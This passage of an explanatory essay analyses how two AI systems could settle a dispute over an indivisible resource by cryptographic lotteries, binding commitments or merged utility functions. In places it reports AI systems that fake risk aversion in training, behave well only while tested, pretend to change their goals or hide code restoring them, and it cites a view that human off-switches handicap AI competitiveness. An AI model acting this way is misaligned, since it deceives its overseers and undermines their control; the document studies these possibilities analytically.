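The results depended on the model. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles in the original format. With the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious to take gambles that the intended character would accept. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards, an unintended effect of the training.

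If training can make a system more averse to risk, it could presumably also make one risk-seeking, so future systems' attitudes to risk may depend heavily on what developers reward. Thornley and MacAskill also warn that an ambitious system that understood its situation might fake risk aversion during training. Tests with small gambles would then show the attitude the developers wanted, even if the system's real attitude were different.

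### How current models bargain

Researchers have also let models bargain with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 2,160 supply-chain negotiations by nine models. The researchers varied the type of buyer, who made the first offer and how patient each side was. The models bargained over how to divide a surplus, so the study can show whether they find a reasonable split but not what they do when no split is possible.

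*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a game that is closer to war. In each round, two models choose to attack or do nothing, without knowing how many rounds there will be, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Each does best by attacking an opponent that does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. Both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The models have no prize to divide or draw lots for, and in the basic version neither can make a binding promise, so the game tests how they handle a commitment problem.

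No published experiment seems to have let language models choose between fighting over an indivisible prize and drawing lots for it. A simple version would give two models the choice that A and B face between a war and a draw with the same odds. In a second version, the loser of the draw could still attack. If models agreed to draw lots in the first version and fought in the second, the result would support Powell's view that the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is commitment. If they fought in both, something about the draw itself or their goals would have to explain it.

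## Could AI systems settle the matter by lottery and bind the loser?

To settle their dispute by lottery, A and B need a random result that neither can rig and something that keeps the loser from attacking afterwards. Cryptographers worked out how to produce such a result in the 1980s, but binding the loser is much harder.

### A toss that neither side can rig

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for their car. If Alice tosses it and tells Bob over the phone that he has lost, he has no reason to believe her. In Blum's simplest solution, they agree on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Alice secretly picks a whole number, applies the function to it and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is even or odd. Alice then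 reveals the number, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that she hasn't changed it. He can't work out anything useful about the number before he guesses, and she can't switch to a different one afterwards.

In effect, Alice puts her number in a sealed envelope. A and B can use the same kind of seal for a draw with odds of 60 to 40. A picks a digit from 0 to 9, seals it together with a long random number so that B can't find the digit by trying all ten, and sends it to B. B replies with a digit of its own, and A opens the seal. They add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. A wins the stock if that digit is from 0 to 5, and B wins if it is from 6 to 9. If either system picks its digit at random, every final digit is equally likely whatever digit the other picks, so each can guarantee fair odds by itself.

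### What happens when one side quits

A learns the result before B does, as soon as it receives B's digit. If A has lost, it can refuse to open the seal. B could then repeat the draw on its own, but that would give A a second chance whenever it lost, raising its overall probability of winning from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages removes this problem completely if the honest side must still produce a fair result when the other quits. In a toss with r rounds of messages on which two honest sides would always agree, one side can shift the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds. Cleve also described a way to limit the bias, in which the two sides toss many times and the majority decides, so a side that quits can change the balance by only one toss. A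 and B could accept a small bias, since both prefer a draw to war if it gives A a chance between 0.54 and 0.64.

The systems can do better by counting one that quits as the loser, so that A gains nothing by refusing to open the seal. Cleve's limit applies when a toss must prevent bias in both directions, but A has no wish to bias the result in B's favour. Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai, in *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, define a "weak" toss, which only has to stop each side from improving its own chances, and they allow for unequal odds.

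Someone still has to establish who quit. *Quantum weak coin flipping with arbitrarily small bias* (2007) points out that the two players may get different results when one cheats, so A and B might both claim the stock. Blum foresaw that Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob's guess never reached her. He has the two sign their main messages and lets a court force them to finish, using a procedure simple enough for a computer to carry out. A and B would need a similar judge, or at least a public record of their messages. Otherwise one could win by jamming the other's connection.

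### Whether the seal would hold

Maji and colleagues note that a weak toss can be almost perfectly fair if one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved that they do. *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) shows that even a somewhat unfair toss by ordinary messages requires one-way functions, so the assumption is hard to avoid. If one system had enough computing power to work through every way the exchange could continue, no such toss would be safe. A toss therefore works best between systems with roughly similar abilities.

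Blum's full method also assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. He judged that 1,000 of the best supercomputers of 1980 could not factor a product of two 80-digit primes within five years. A product of that size is now far too small to be secure. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised organisations that still rely on RSA, an encryption system that depends on factoring, to use at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 digits.

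The same advisory followed private reports from AI companies about weaknesses in current cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from its wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves.

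A and B could avoid these weaknesses by making the seal with a hash function, which scrambles its input and has little mathematical structure to exploit. Cook (2026) writes in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that few people expect quantum computers or mathematical breakthroughs to threaten hash functions or AES, a widely used cipher. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos improved an attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven, but Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, sees no threat to the full cipher. To sign messages, the systems could use one of the newer standards based on lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic has found a quantum attack on those too, but that it would take more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations.

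The seal has to stay closed only between A's message and B's reply, so it wouldn't matter if someone learned to open it a year later. But a system that had already secretly learned to open it could rig the toss. The AI companies told the government what they had found, but a system that could break the seal would have a strong reason not to tell its rival. Quantum messages allow a toss with as little bias as the parties want, without assuming that the seal is hard to break, though *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping* (2019) shows that the parties would have to exchange impractically many messages. If A and B could meet in one place, they could also use a physical device that both had inspected.

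### How weak the loser has to be

Once A has won the draw, B gets nothing from peace. If B's chance of winning a war is q, attacking is worth 0.9q to it, so B attacks if it has any chance of winning. Reducing q from 0.4 to 0.01 wouldn't deter B, because attacking would still be worth 0.009.

B would accept losing the draw even with a higher chance of victory in war if attacking also meant losing something else. Before the draw, B could deposit property with a third party and agree to forfeit it by attacking. B then keeps the peace if the property is worth at least 0.9q to it. A deposit worth 0.09 is enough if B's chance of victory falls to 0.1, but B must deposit 0.36 if its chance stays at 0.4. A would have to deposit 0.54 if its chance stayed at 0.6. The property could be something only its owner values, such as the records of a long calculation, but the third party must be able to stop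 both systems from taking it.

B might also make itself unwilling to fight. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts changes to a system's own values as a form of commitment. B could arrange to stop wanting the stock if it lost the draw, and it would then have no reason to fight for the stock, however likely it was to win. People can't normally do this, and A would need good evidence that B had done it.

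### Disarming before the draw

Since neither system knows beforehand which will lose the draw, both would have to disarm. Cutting both arsenals in half may achieve nothing, because B's chance of winning a war could still be 0.4. The winner of the draw has to end up with weapons that the loser lacks. A and B could give all their weapons to a neutral custodian, which would pass them to the winner.

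The risk of attack is greatest while the systems are handing over their weapons before the draw. The draw is worth 0.6 to A, which prefers to attack if its chance of victory rises above 0.667, because war is then worth more to it than the draw. The draw is worth 0.4 to B, which prefers to attack if A's chance falls below 0.556. The systems therefore have to hand over their weapons in batches small enough to keep A's chance between these two thresholds.

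The batches may have to shrink as the handover goes on, because a war with fewer weapons would probably do less damage. If it destroyed only 1% of the stock, A's chance would have to stay between 0.596 and 0.606. A small arsenal that B had hidden would also matter more at the end than at the beginning, when A could still match it. After the last batch, both systems are powerless against the custodian.

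### Building a successor

A and B could build a custodian instead of finding one. They would jointly design a successor system, transfer the stock and their weapons to it, and let it hold the draw and then pursue the winner's goal. The successor could instead pursue a compromise between the two goals, which might make the draw unnecessary.

A and B may find it easier to trust a system they build together than a rival's promise, because each can check every part of it during construction, whereas neither designed the other. They also don't have to predict how the loser will react to the result, because the loser no longer controls anything. But they would still have to transfer their weapons to it in small batches, and neither could be sure that the other had handed over everything. They could also end up in a dispute over the design, since DiGiovanni lists the contents of a successor's specification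 among the things AI systems might bargain over.

### Commitments that respond to each other

A and B could also keep their weapons and give irrevocable control over them to programs that read each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues worked out what such conditional commitments can achieve in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible and is aggressive otherwise. If both do, neither can gain by switching to an aggressive approach, because the other side's lawyer would respond in kind.

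Another of their examples resembles the dispute between A and B. Two players each choose to fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting whatever the other does, so without commitments they both fight. A fair draw to decide who relinquishes would be worth 5 to each on average, but the loser would then rather fight and get 2 than relinquish and get nothing.

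Kalai and colleagues solve this by having each player submit a commitment with a proposed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the lotteries match, a fixed rule adds the random numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. In the running example, A gets the stock if the result is below 0.6, and B gets it otherwise. If the lotteries differ, both fall back to fighting. B can't improve its odds by choosing a particular number, because A's number is random, and it can't gain by proposing a different lottery, because that leads to war. The programs carry out the result, so the loser has no chance to reconsider.

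The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of options. If the players could together reach a result, including an average over a lottery, that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, then some pair of commitments produces that result in equilibrium. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own commitment. The results covered include every efficient one that meets this condition, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

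The lottery requires shared randomness. In an earlier model by Moshe Tennenholtz, programs could read each other but drew their random numbers separately. Kalai and colleagues show that in a variant of the game above, separate draws reduce the best equal result from 5 each to 3.125 each, because sometimes both players fight and sometimes both relinquish.

The theorem shows only that A and B could settle. War is still an equilibrium, and so are lotteries that give A a 0.55 or 0.63 chance of winning. To settle, both players have to propose exactly the same lottery, which Kalai and colleagues think is fairly likely if the players can talk first. The proof also assumes that each player's commitment can respond to the other's actual commitment. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extend the approach to players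 with private information. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium, since they may commit at different times and misjudge what the other has done.

### Checking that the code is real

B could show A a program that accepts defeat while running one that doesn't. Letting A inspect a copy of B's code wouldn't prove that B was running the same code. Even if A could examine B's machines directly, B might have another copy elsewhere, set to start up if B lost the draw. Full access would also help A find B's weaknesses and so improve A's odds in a war, which gives B a reason to refuse even if it intends to accept the result.

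A third party could run both programs on its own server, or certify which program controls which weapons. A and B would then have to trust the third party to be competent, honest and hard to attack. If it were also strong enough to punish the loser for attacking, A and B would hardly need to read each other's code. A company or a government might be able to act as the third party as long as AI systems run in data centres that people control.

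Even genuine code may be hard to interpret. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a contract. Running a copy to see how it reacts to losing might not help, because the copy could recognise the test and behave well until it was over. A more promising approach is to put a short, readable program in charge of the weapons and inspect only that. A would then have to check the hardware to make sure that the program controlled all of B's weapons.

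Computation also limits how the programs can respond to each other. If A's program predicts B's by running it, and B's does the same to A's, neither ever finishes. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example of two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Their commitments avoid this problem by responding to what the other player submitted, not to the resulting action. A and B would only need to check that their proposed lotteries matched. This takes almost no computing power, but a trivial difference between the two proposals could start a war, so A and B would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

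### Systems that can fight before they can commit

DiGiovanni expects AI systems' ability to make commitments to change over time. For example, they might need better interpretability tools, which reveal how a model works inside, before they could verify each other's promises. A and B might therefore be able to fight years before they could hold a binding lottery.

The two systems could wait, but only if waiting loses them less than war would. Suppose neither can use the stock in the meantime, the delay uses up a fraction of its value, and war would destroy a tenth of it. At odds of 60 to 40, both prefer waiting to fighting as long as the delay uses up less than a tenth.

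Changes in power would make waiting harder. A can't yet bind itself to today's odds, so if B expected to be much weaker by the time a draw was possible, it would have the same reason to fight now as the declining side in a preventive war.

Partial commitments might help. DiGiovanni suggests that a system could hand its later bargaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or that its published specification could include strong norms of impartiality. Developers could write such norms before the systems could inspect each other, though outsiders would need a way to check that training had worked.

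### Many small draws

The loser has less reason to attack if the stock consists of many separate items and the systems draw lots for each one. If there are 1,000 items of equal value and A has a 0.6 chance of winning each, A ends up with between 54% and 64% of them about 199 times in 200. The draws then effectively divide the stock so that neither side gains by attacking, and the result needs almost no enforcement. With only 100 items, there is about a 27% chance that one side does badly enough to prefer war.

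The systems could also draw lots each year for the use of a single indivisible stock, so this year's loser would still have a chance next year. After losing this year's draw, B expects 0.4 of the remaining value, so it prefers waiting to a war worth 0.36 if one year's use is less than a tenth of the total value. In the long run, this amounts to taking turns and likewise requires trusting the current holder to give up the stock.

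Neither method helps a system that needs most of the stock permanently. If A and B each need 0.8 of it, a single draw for the whole stock gives A a 60% chance of success and B a 40% chance. If they split the stock into ten equal parts and draw for each, A's chance of getting at least eight falls to about 17% and B's to about 1%. Both would rather fight than accept those odds. Systems that refuse any division therefore have to use a single draw for the whole stock, which gives the loser the strongest reason to attack.

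## Would merging the two utility functions remove the dispute?

Instead of drawing lots for the stock, A and B could build a successor system with a merged utility function, usually a weighted sum of their own. If A's weight is w, the successor ranks outcomes by w times A's utility plus (1 − w) times B's. After the handover, only the successor is left, so it has no other system to fight. But B will agree to the merger only if the successor would do enough for B's goal, and a weighted sum can give B nothing.

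In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared AI systems with companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers may not act in its owners' interests. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, presumably because a successor built to pursue an agreed goal need not have interests of its own.

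The idea is now often called a values handshake. LessWrong's collection of forum posts on the subject, *Values handshakes*, takes its definition from *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a playful essay about God posted on April Fools' Day. In Alexander's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, they can merge into a "child" that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander thinks this is better than giving each AI its own part of the universe, because the child can use every resource for whichever product it suits and can present a united front to any third party.

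However, a 60-40 mix of products is not what a weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would usually produce.

### What Harsanyi proved

The argument for a weighted sum comes from ethics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered a planner who ranks outcomes for a society. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) summarise the result, if the planner and all the individuals maximise expected utility, and the planner respects the individuals' unanimous preferences between gambles, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. In a merger, the successor is the planner, and A and B are the individuals.

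Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Adapted to A and B, it starts by setting each system's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Take some outcome that is worth a to A and b to B, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives A its a and B its b, and tails gives both of them 0.
- Heads gives A its a and B 0, and tails gives A 0 and B its b.

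Each system has an even chance of the same result in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and the successor must be too. The successor's value for the outcome (a, b) is therefore its value for (a, 0) plus its value for (0, b). If B gets 0 either way, the successor has to rank gambles as A does, so its value for (a, 0) is a times a fixed number, A's weight. The same reasoning gives B's weight, so the successor's value for (a, b) is a weighted sum of a and b.

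In the first toss A and B win or lose together, and in the second one wins and the other loses. A successor that cared about fairness might prefer the first, but the proof rules this out because neither A nor B prefers it. A weighted sum therefore assigns no value to an equal result for its own sake.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for A can go with any outcome for B, which isn't true if both want the same stock. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, and that other proofs avoid it but don't give a unique set of weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also reports that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake. This led others to supply new proofs, and the theorem itself is not in doubt.

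Its conclusion depends on which shared preferences the successor must respect. Mongin (1994) states a version that requires only that the planner be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this version allows negative weights, so a successor could satisfy it while working against B. To rule that out, the successor must also prefer whatever A and B both prefer.

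### Why the larger weight takes everything

Suppose A and B are risk-neutral, so that A values its share at x and B values the rest at 1 − x. The successor maximises wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). With w = 0.6, this is 0.4 + 0.2x, which rises with A's share. A 60-40 split scores 0.52, and giving A the whole stock scores 0.60. The successor therefore gives A everything. B could expect 0.36 from war, so it refuses to merge.

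The successor gives everything to A if A's weight is above 0.5, so lowering the weight from 0.99 to 0.51 changes nothing. Below 0.5, everything goes to B. At exactly 0.5, every division scores the same, so the successor has no reason to choose 60-40 over any other split. If it then found that A could use the hardware 1% more efficiently than B, it would give A the whole stock.

Alexander's child AI would have the same problem. If paperclips and thumbtacks take equal resources, an AI that maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks makes only paperclips. To get the mix Alexander describes, the two AIs would have to give their child a different goal.

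The result is no better for the other goals that make a stock hard to divide. Two risk-seeking systems that each value a share at the square of its size would create a successor that gave everything to one of them. Two systems that each needed 0.8 of the stock would do the same. In these cases, there isn't even a weight that makes an intermediate split as good as the extremes.

### Drawing the weights at random

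Later forum debates produced a fix, in which A and B bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one weight from it, and build the successor with that weight. In the running example, they could agree on a 60% chance that A's weight is above a half and a 40% chance that B's is. The merger would then be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, because it is a lottery that destroys no value and the successor enforces the result.

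*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) uses the same device in a more general setting, where two parties build a machine to act for them. The paper assumes that the machine can generate random numbers before it receives any input and use them once to choose between policies. A policy is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for both parties, only if it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. So when the parties have the same beliefs, every efficient deal maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions. But the sum doesn't determine which deal to choose when many have the same score, as they do for A and B at a weight of 0.5.

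Critch suggests curving the parties' utility functions slightly so that a single deal scores highest. Suppose the successor values a share s at s − 0.05s² for each system, instead of at s. A weight of about 0.505 on A's utility then gives A 0.6 of the stock. But the weight has to be precise, since 0.52 would give A 0.88 and 0.53 would give it everything. The method also works only for systems that would accept a split, because two risk-seeking systems would still be risk-seeking after such a slight change to their utilities.

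In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) had already found a case that weights alone can't solve. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same goal for staples. A successor that adds these utilities pursues whichever target it is more likely to reach, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely target can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the targets, but the successor would never value the toss above its better option, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of the utilities of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be able to merge only into an irrational one, and that we need a broader definition of rationality.

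A simpler solution is to toss the coin first and then build a successor with the winner's goal. Alternatively, A and B can write the toss into the goal itself, so that the successor wants paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. This is an ordinary utility function over outcomes that include the toss, so it is consistent with expected utility theory. Dai's example shows that a fixed weighted sum isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the successor can't be an expected utility maximizer.

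### When a merger does better than a draw

Merging works without a draw if both systems are risk-averse. Suppose each values a share at its square root and A's weight is 0.6. The first units that go to B add a lot to its utility, so the successor moves resources to B until another unit would add the same amount to the weighted sum whichever system received it. A then has about 0.69 of the stock and B has 0.31. Their utilities are about 0.83 and 0.55, well above the 0.6 and 0.4 they would get from a draw. The weight also need not be chosen as precisely as for risk-neutral systems, since any weight for A between about 0.41 and 0.71 leaves both better off than war.

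Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the curve describing how a party feels about gambles also determines how far the planner will go to avoid inequality. For example, a sum of square roots ranks five units each above ten for one party and none for the other, although the total is the same. A and B's successor shares the stock only because A and B dislike risk. But two risk-averse systems already have a wide range of splits that they prefer to war, so they have little need to merge to settle this dispute.

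A merger is more useful if one object can serve both goals. Suppose the whole stock must go to a single use. Using it for A's goal is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, using it for B's goal is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and using it for a combined purpose is worth 0.7 to each. A draw that both would accept has an expected value of at most 0.64 to A and at most 0.46 to B, so both prefer the combined purpose. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the two utility functions would also choose it, for any weight on A's between 0.3 and 0.7.

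The same can be true of all-or-nothing goals. If Dai's successor could design an object that counted as both a paperclip and a staple, it could meet both 60% targets at once, even though the original AIs couldn't both succeed by dividing the universe. Whether such objects exist depends on how narrow the goals are. A system that wants a calculation done might not care what else the hardware does, but a system that wants hardware to run only its own programs rules out sharing it.

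A and B could also agree to a combined use by treaty, without merging. But they would have to think of it before they signed, or reopen negotiations whenever one of them had a new idea. A successor that cares about both goals has a reason to keep looking for combined uses, and it has no negotiating partner to hide information from.

### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

A successor would share more readily if it multiplied the two utilities. A product is zero if either party gets nothing, so giving more to A can't make up for leaving B with nothing. For risk-neutral systems, the plain product x(1 − x) is greatest at an even split, which A would refuse because it expects 0.54 from war. But if the successor raises A's utility to the power 0.6 and B's to the power 0.4 before multiplying, the product is greatest at a 60-40 split. This would also give Alexander's child AI the mix that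 he wanted.

Multiplying utilities is part of an approach known as Nash bargaining. *unpacking geometric rationality* points out that this approach can rank a gamble above every certain outcome, which no expected-utility maximiser does. If the stock is indivisible, giving it to either system for certain makes the product zero. But a draw that A wins with probability 0.6 scores about 0.51, because the successor multiplies the two systems' expected utilities, and both are above zero.

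This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility, under which adding the same chance of a third option to two alternatives should not change how they rank. Here, "all to A" and "all to B" rank equally because both score zero. But mixing an even chance of "all to B" into each turns the first into a fair draw, which scores 0.5, while the second is still "all to B", which scores zero.

The violation could cause trouble after the draw. Suppose B has won. If the successor now recalculates the product, giving B the stock scores zero and holding another draw scores 0.51, so it keeps drawing and never hands over the stock. To avoid this, it has to keep to the plan it adopted at the start. *unpacking geometric rationality* credits this feature to Garrabrant, who describes Nash bargaining as a way for agents to agree on a policy instead of an action.

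*On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that an agent can give up independence without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. That seems right for this dispute, as long as the successor keeps to its plan. But a successor that tosses a coin once and then serves the winner acts exactly like one whose goal includes the toss. Multiplying utilities gives A and B a convenient way to choose a deal, and when the stock is indivisible, that deal is again a lottery.

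### When the two systems have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, which assumes that the probabilities are known and objective, as Pivato and Tchouante note. Critch shows that fixed weights on the two utility functions can waste value when the parties disagree about the facts.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide how to divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But if it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and gives Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities would not follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds,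 the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever colour it sees.

To get the better result, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot saw. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the cake. Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy follows this rule. The robot uses each party's own beliefs to judge what would serve that party, and over time it gives more weight to the goals of whoever predicts its observations better. If the parties' beliefs are identical, the weights don't change and the result is Harsanyi's.

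An honest disagreement between A and B could therefore replace the random draw. Suppose the stock is indivisible and the merged utility function starts with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A thinks there is an 80% chance that a new reactor design will work, and B thinks the chance is 30%. If the reactor works, the weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and A gets the stock. If it fails, they become 0.3 and 0.7, and B gets it. A therefore thinks the merger gives it an 80% chance of getting the stock, and B thinks its own chance is 70%. Both are far better than the chance either could get from any draw that the other would accept.

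A and B can't both be right, and one of them will end up with nothing. The weights may also keep changing for as long as the successor operates. If A repeatedly assigns a probability of 0.8 to what the successor then observes, and B assigns 0.9, B's weight exceeds A's after four observations. If the successor could still reassign the stock, it would then take it from A only because B's forecasts were slightly better.

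Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic if one has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Alice would then want to learn from Bob, and they might trade control of the machine for information. They might also misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Pareto optimality isn't enough to make a deal acceptable, because a machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal too.

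### Changing one's own goal

Alexander's two AIs merge by rewriting their own programming. A could do something similar without B's help, by giving B's goal some weight in its own utility function. A would judge this change by its current goal, and a future A that also cared about B's goal would do less for the current one. Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their goals for this reason. The change can still serve A's current goal if it makes others treat A better. If A could expect B to respond by disarming and leaving it with 0.6 of the stock, its original goal would gain, since war offers only 0.54.

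A benefits from changing its goal only because B believes the change is real, so A would do better still by pretending. A might also make the change but hide a program that later restores its old goal. The converted A wouldn't want that to happen, so it would have to search its own code for anything its earlier self had hidden. Because B knows all this, it would probably concede less to the converted A than to a successor it had helped build.

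A system that has changed its goal once may also be easier to lead further from its original goal. Suppose A and B both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to what each originally wanted. They then meet C, a third system that wants what B originally wanted and hates what A originally wanted. C offers to cooperate if they adopt its goal. The three could then produce 1.5 units of what B originally wanted and none of what A originally wanted, whereas a war with C would leave A and B with 0.4 units of each. Under their shared goal, C's offer is worth 0.75 and war is worth 0.4, so they accept. A has agreed to both changes, even though together they leave it with none of what it originally wanted.

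A could prevent this by including in its new goal a rule against any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal. B might not object to this rule, but C would, and A might find it harder to join other alliances.

### Systems with no written goal

Two neural networks would have trouble adding their utility functions together, because nobody can simply read a network's goals, if it has any, from its numerical weights. Most of this theory assumes instead that A can write down its utility function and hand it to B.

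Participants in the forum debates have given several replies. The systems might not need to state their goals if they could find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They might redesign themselves over time to have explicit goals, partly to make cooperation easier. Or they might negotiate a successor with compromise values, as people negotiate a constitution, without using a utility function.

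Critch surveys several methods for training one system on multiple objectives. A and B could also train a successor on utility functions estimated from their choices, but Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that this successor might satisfy neither. A and B would also have to be sure that the part of the network they had copied was the part that controlled behaviour. There seems to be no published experiment in which two AI systems agreed on a joint goal and trained a successor to pursue it.

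An imperfect merger might still come close to a weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker only slightly violates the unanimous preferences of the people it acts for, its utility function is approximately a weighted sum of theirs. A small error in the weights changes the division only slightly if the systems are risk-averse, but it could move the whole stock from one system to the other if they are risk-neutral and their weights are close to a half.

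Some differences between the systems could rule out a merger even if both had clear goals. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* considers an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it, and that must ensure any successor it builds does the same. Such an AI apparently couldn't merge with one that refused this control. If A had to keep a human-controlled off-switch and B would not join a successor that had one, they would have to rely on a treaty or a draw. The post warns that the ability to merge may be important to an AI's competitiveness, so developers who keep their systems under human control might put them at a disadvantage.

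## What if the two sides cannot agree on the odds or the weights?

A draw settles a dispute only if both sides accept the odds, and a merger only if both accept the weights. In the running example, both systems prefer a draw to war if it gives A a chance between 0.54 and 0.64, but they may still fail to agree on a number in that range. If they disagree about who would win a war, there may be no odds that both would accept. If they agree about that, each may still bind itself to terms that the other won't accept. Either problem can also prevent a deal over a divisible stock, so indivisibility matters here only if it makes these problems worse.

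### When both sides expect to win

Suppose A and B each believe they would win a war with probability 0.7. If war destroys a fraction d of the stock, each wants at least a 0.7(1 − d) chance in a draw. Their chances must sum to 1, so a draw can satisfy both only if 1.4(1 − d) is at most 1, which means war must destroy at least about 29% of the stock. If war destroys only 10%, each wants at least a 0.63 chance, and no draw can satisfy both.

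Risk-neutral systems can't agree even if the stock is divisible, because each wants at least a 0.63 share. But indivisibility makes the problem worse for risk-averse systems. If the utility of a share is its square root, war is worth 0.664 to each system, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.441. Both would therefore accept an even split, even though each thinks it would probably win. If the whole stock has to go to one of them, each wants at least a 0.664 chance of winning the draw, so they can't agree.

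A merger has the same weakness. The 60-40 merger that Alexander described on his blog, Slate Star Codex, requires both AIs to agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Two risk-neutral AIs that each expected to win would want conflicting weights. If they drew the weights at random, they would want conflicting odds for that draw.

Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so A and B have a reason to share what they know, though they may find this difficult. Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse information differently. A would also have trouble measuring and interpreting B, though two systems with similar training might analyse the evidence in similar ways.

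### Evidence that gives away an advantage

If B is stronger than A thinks, B could try to prove it. When proof has no downside, A tends to learn how strong B is, because strong systems prove their strength and A can assume that any system that refuses is weak.

But proof may not help B enough to be worth the risk. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 if B is strong and 0.9 if B is weak, and A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. A makes a single offer. It could offer B a 0.36 chance of winning a draw, which B would accept either way, and keep a 0.64 chance. Or it could offer 0.09, which only a weak B would accept. A would then get 0.91 if B is weak and a war worth 0.54 if B is strong, for an average of about 0.84. Because this is more than 0.64, A makes the lower offer, and if B is strong, they fight.

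A strong B could prevent this war by letting A inspect its weapons. A would then offer 0.36, but B already expects 0.36 from war, so B gains nothing from the inspection. If the inspection also shows A where to strike, B is better off refusing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give a similar example, adapted from work by Slantchev and Tarar. A country has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival doesn't know which. Without knowing, the rival won't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors assessing the country's strength would also find the weak point, so even a strong country may keep them out and end up at war.

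In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B submits a program that releases its evidence only if A's program is bound to offer terms that fit the evidence and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise B's program keeps the evidence secret and punishes A. They prove that this can support every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it and kept their secrets. An earlier theorem, for players who couldn't prove their claims, covered only deals that gave nobody a reason to lie.

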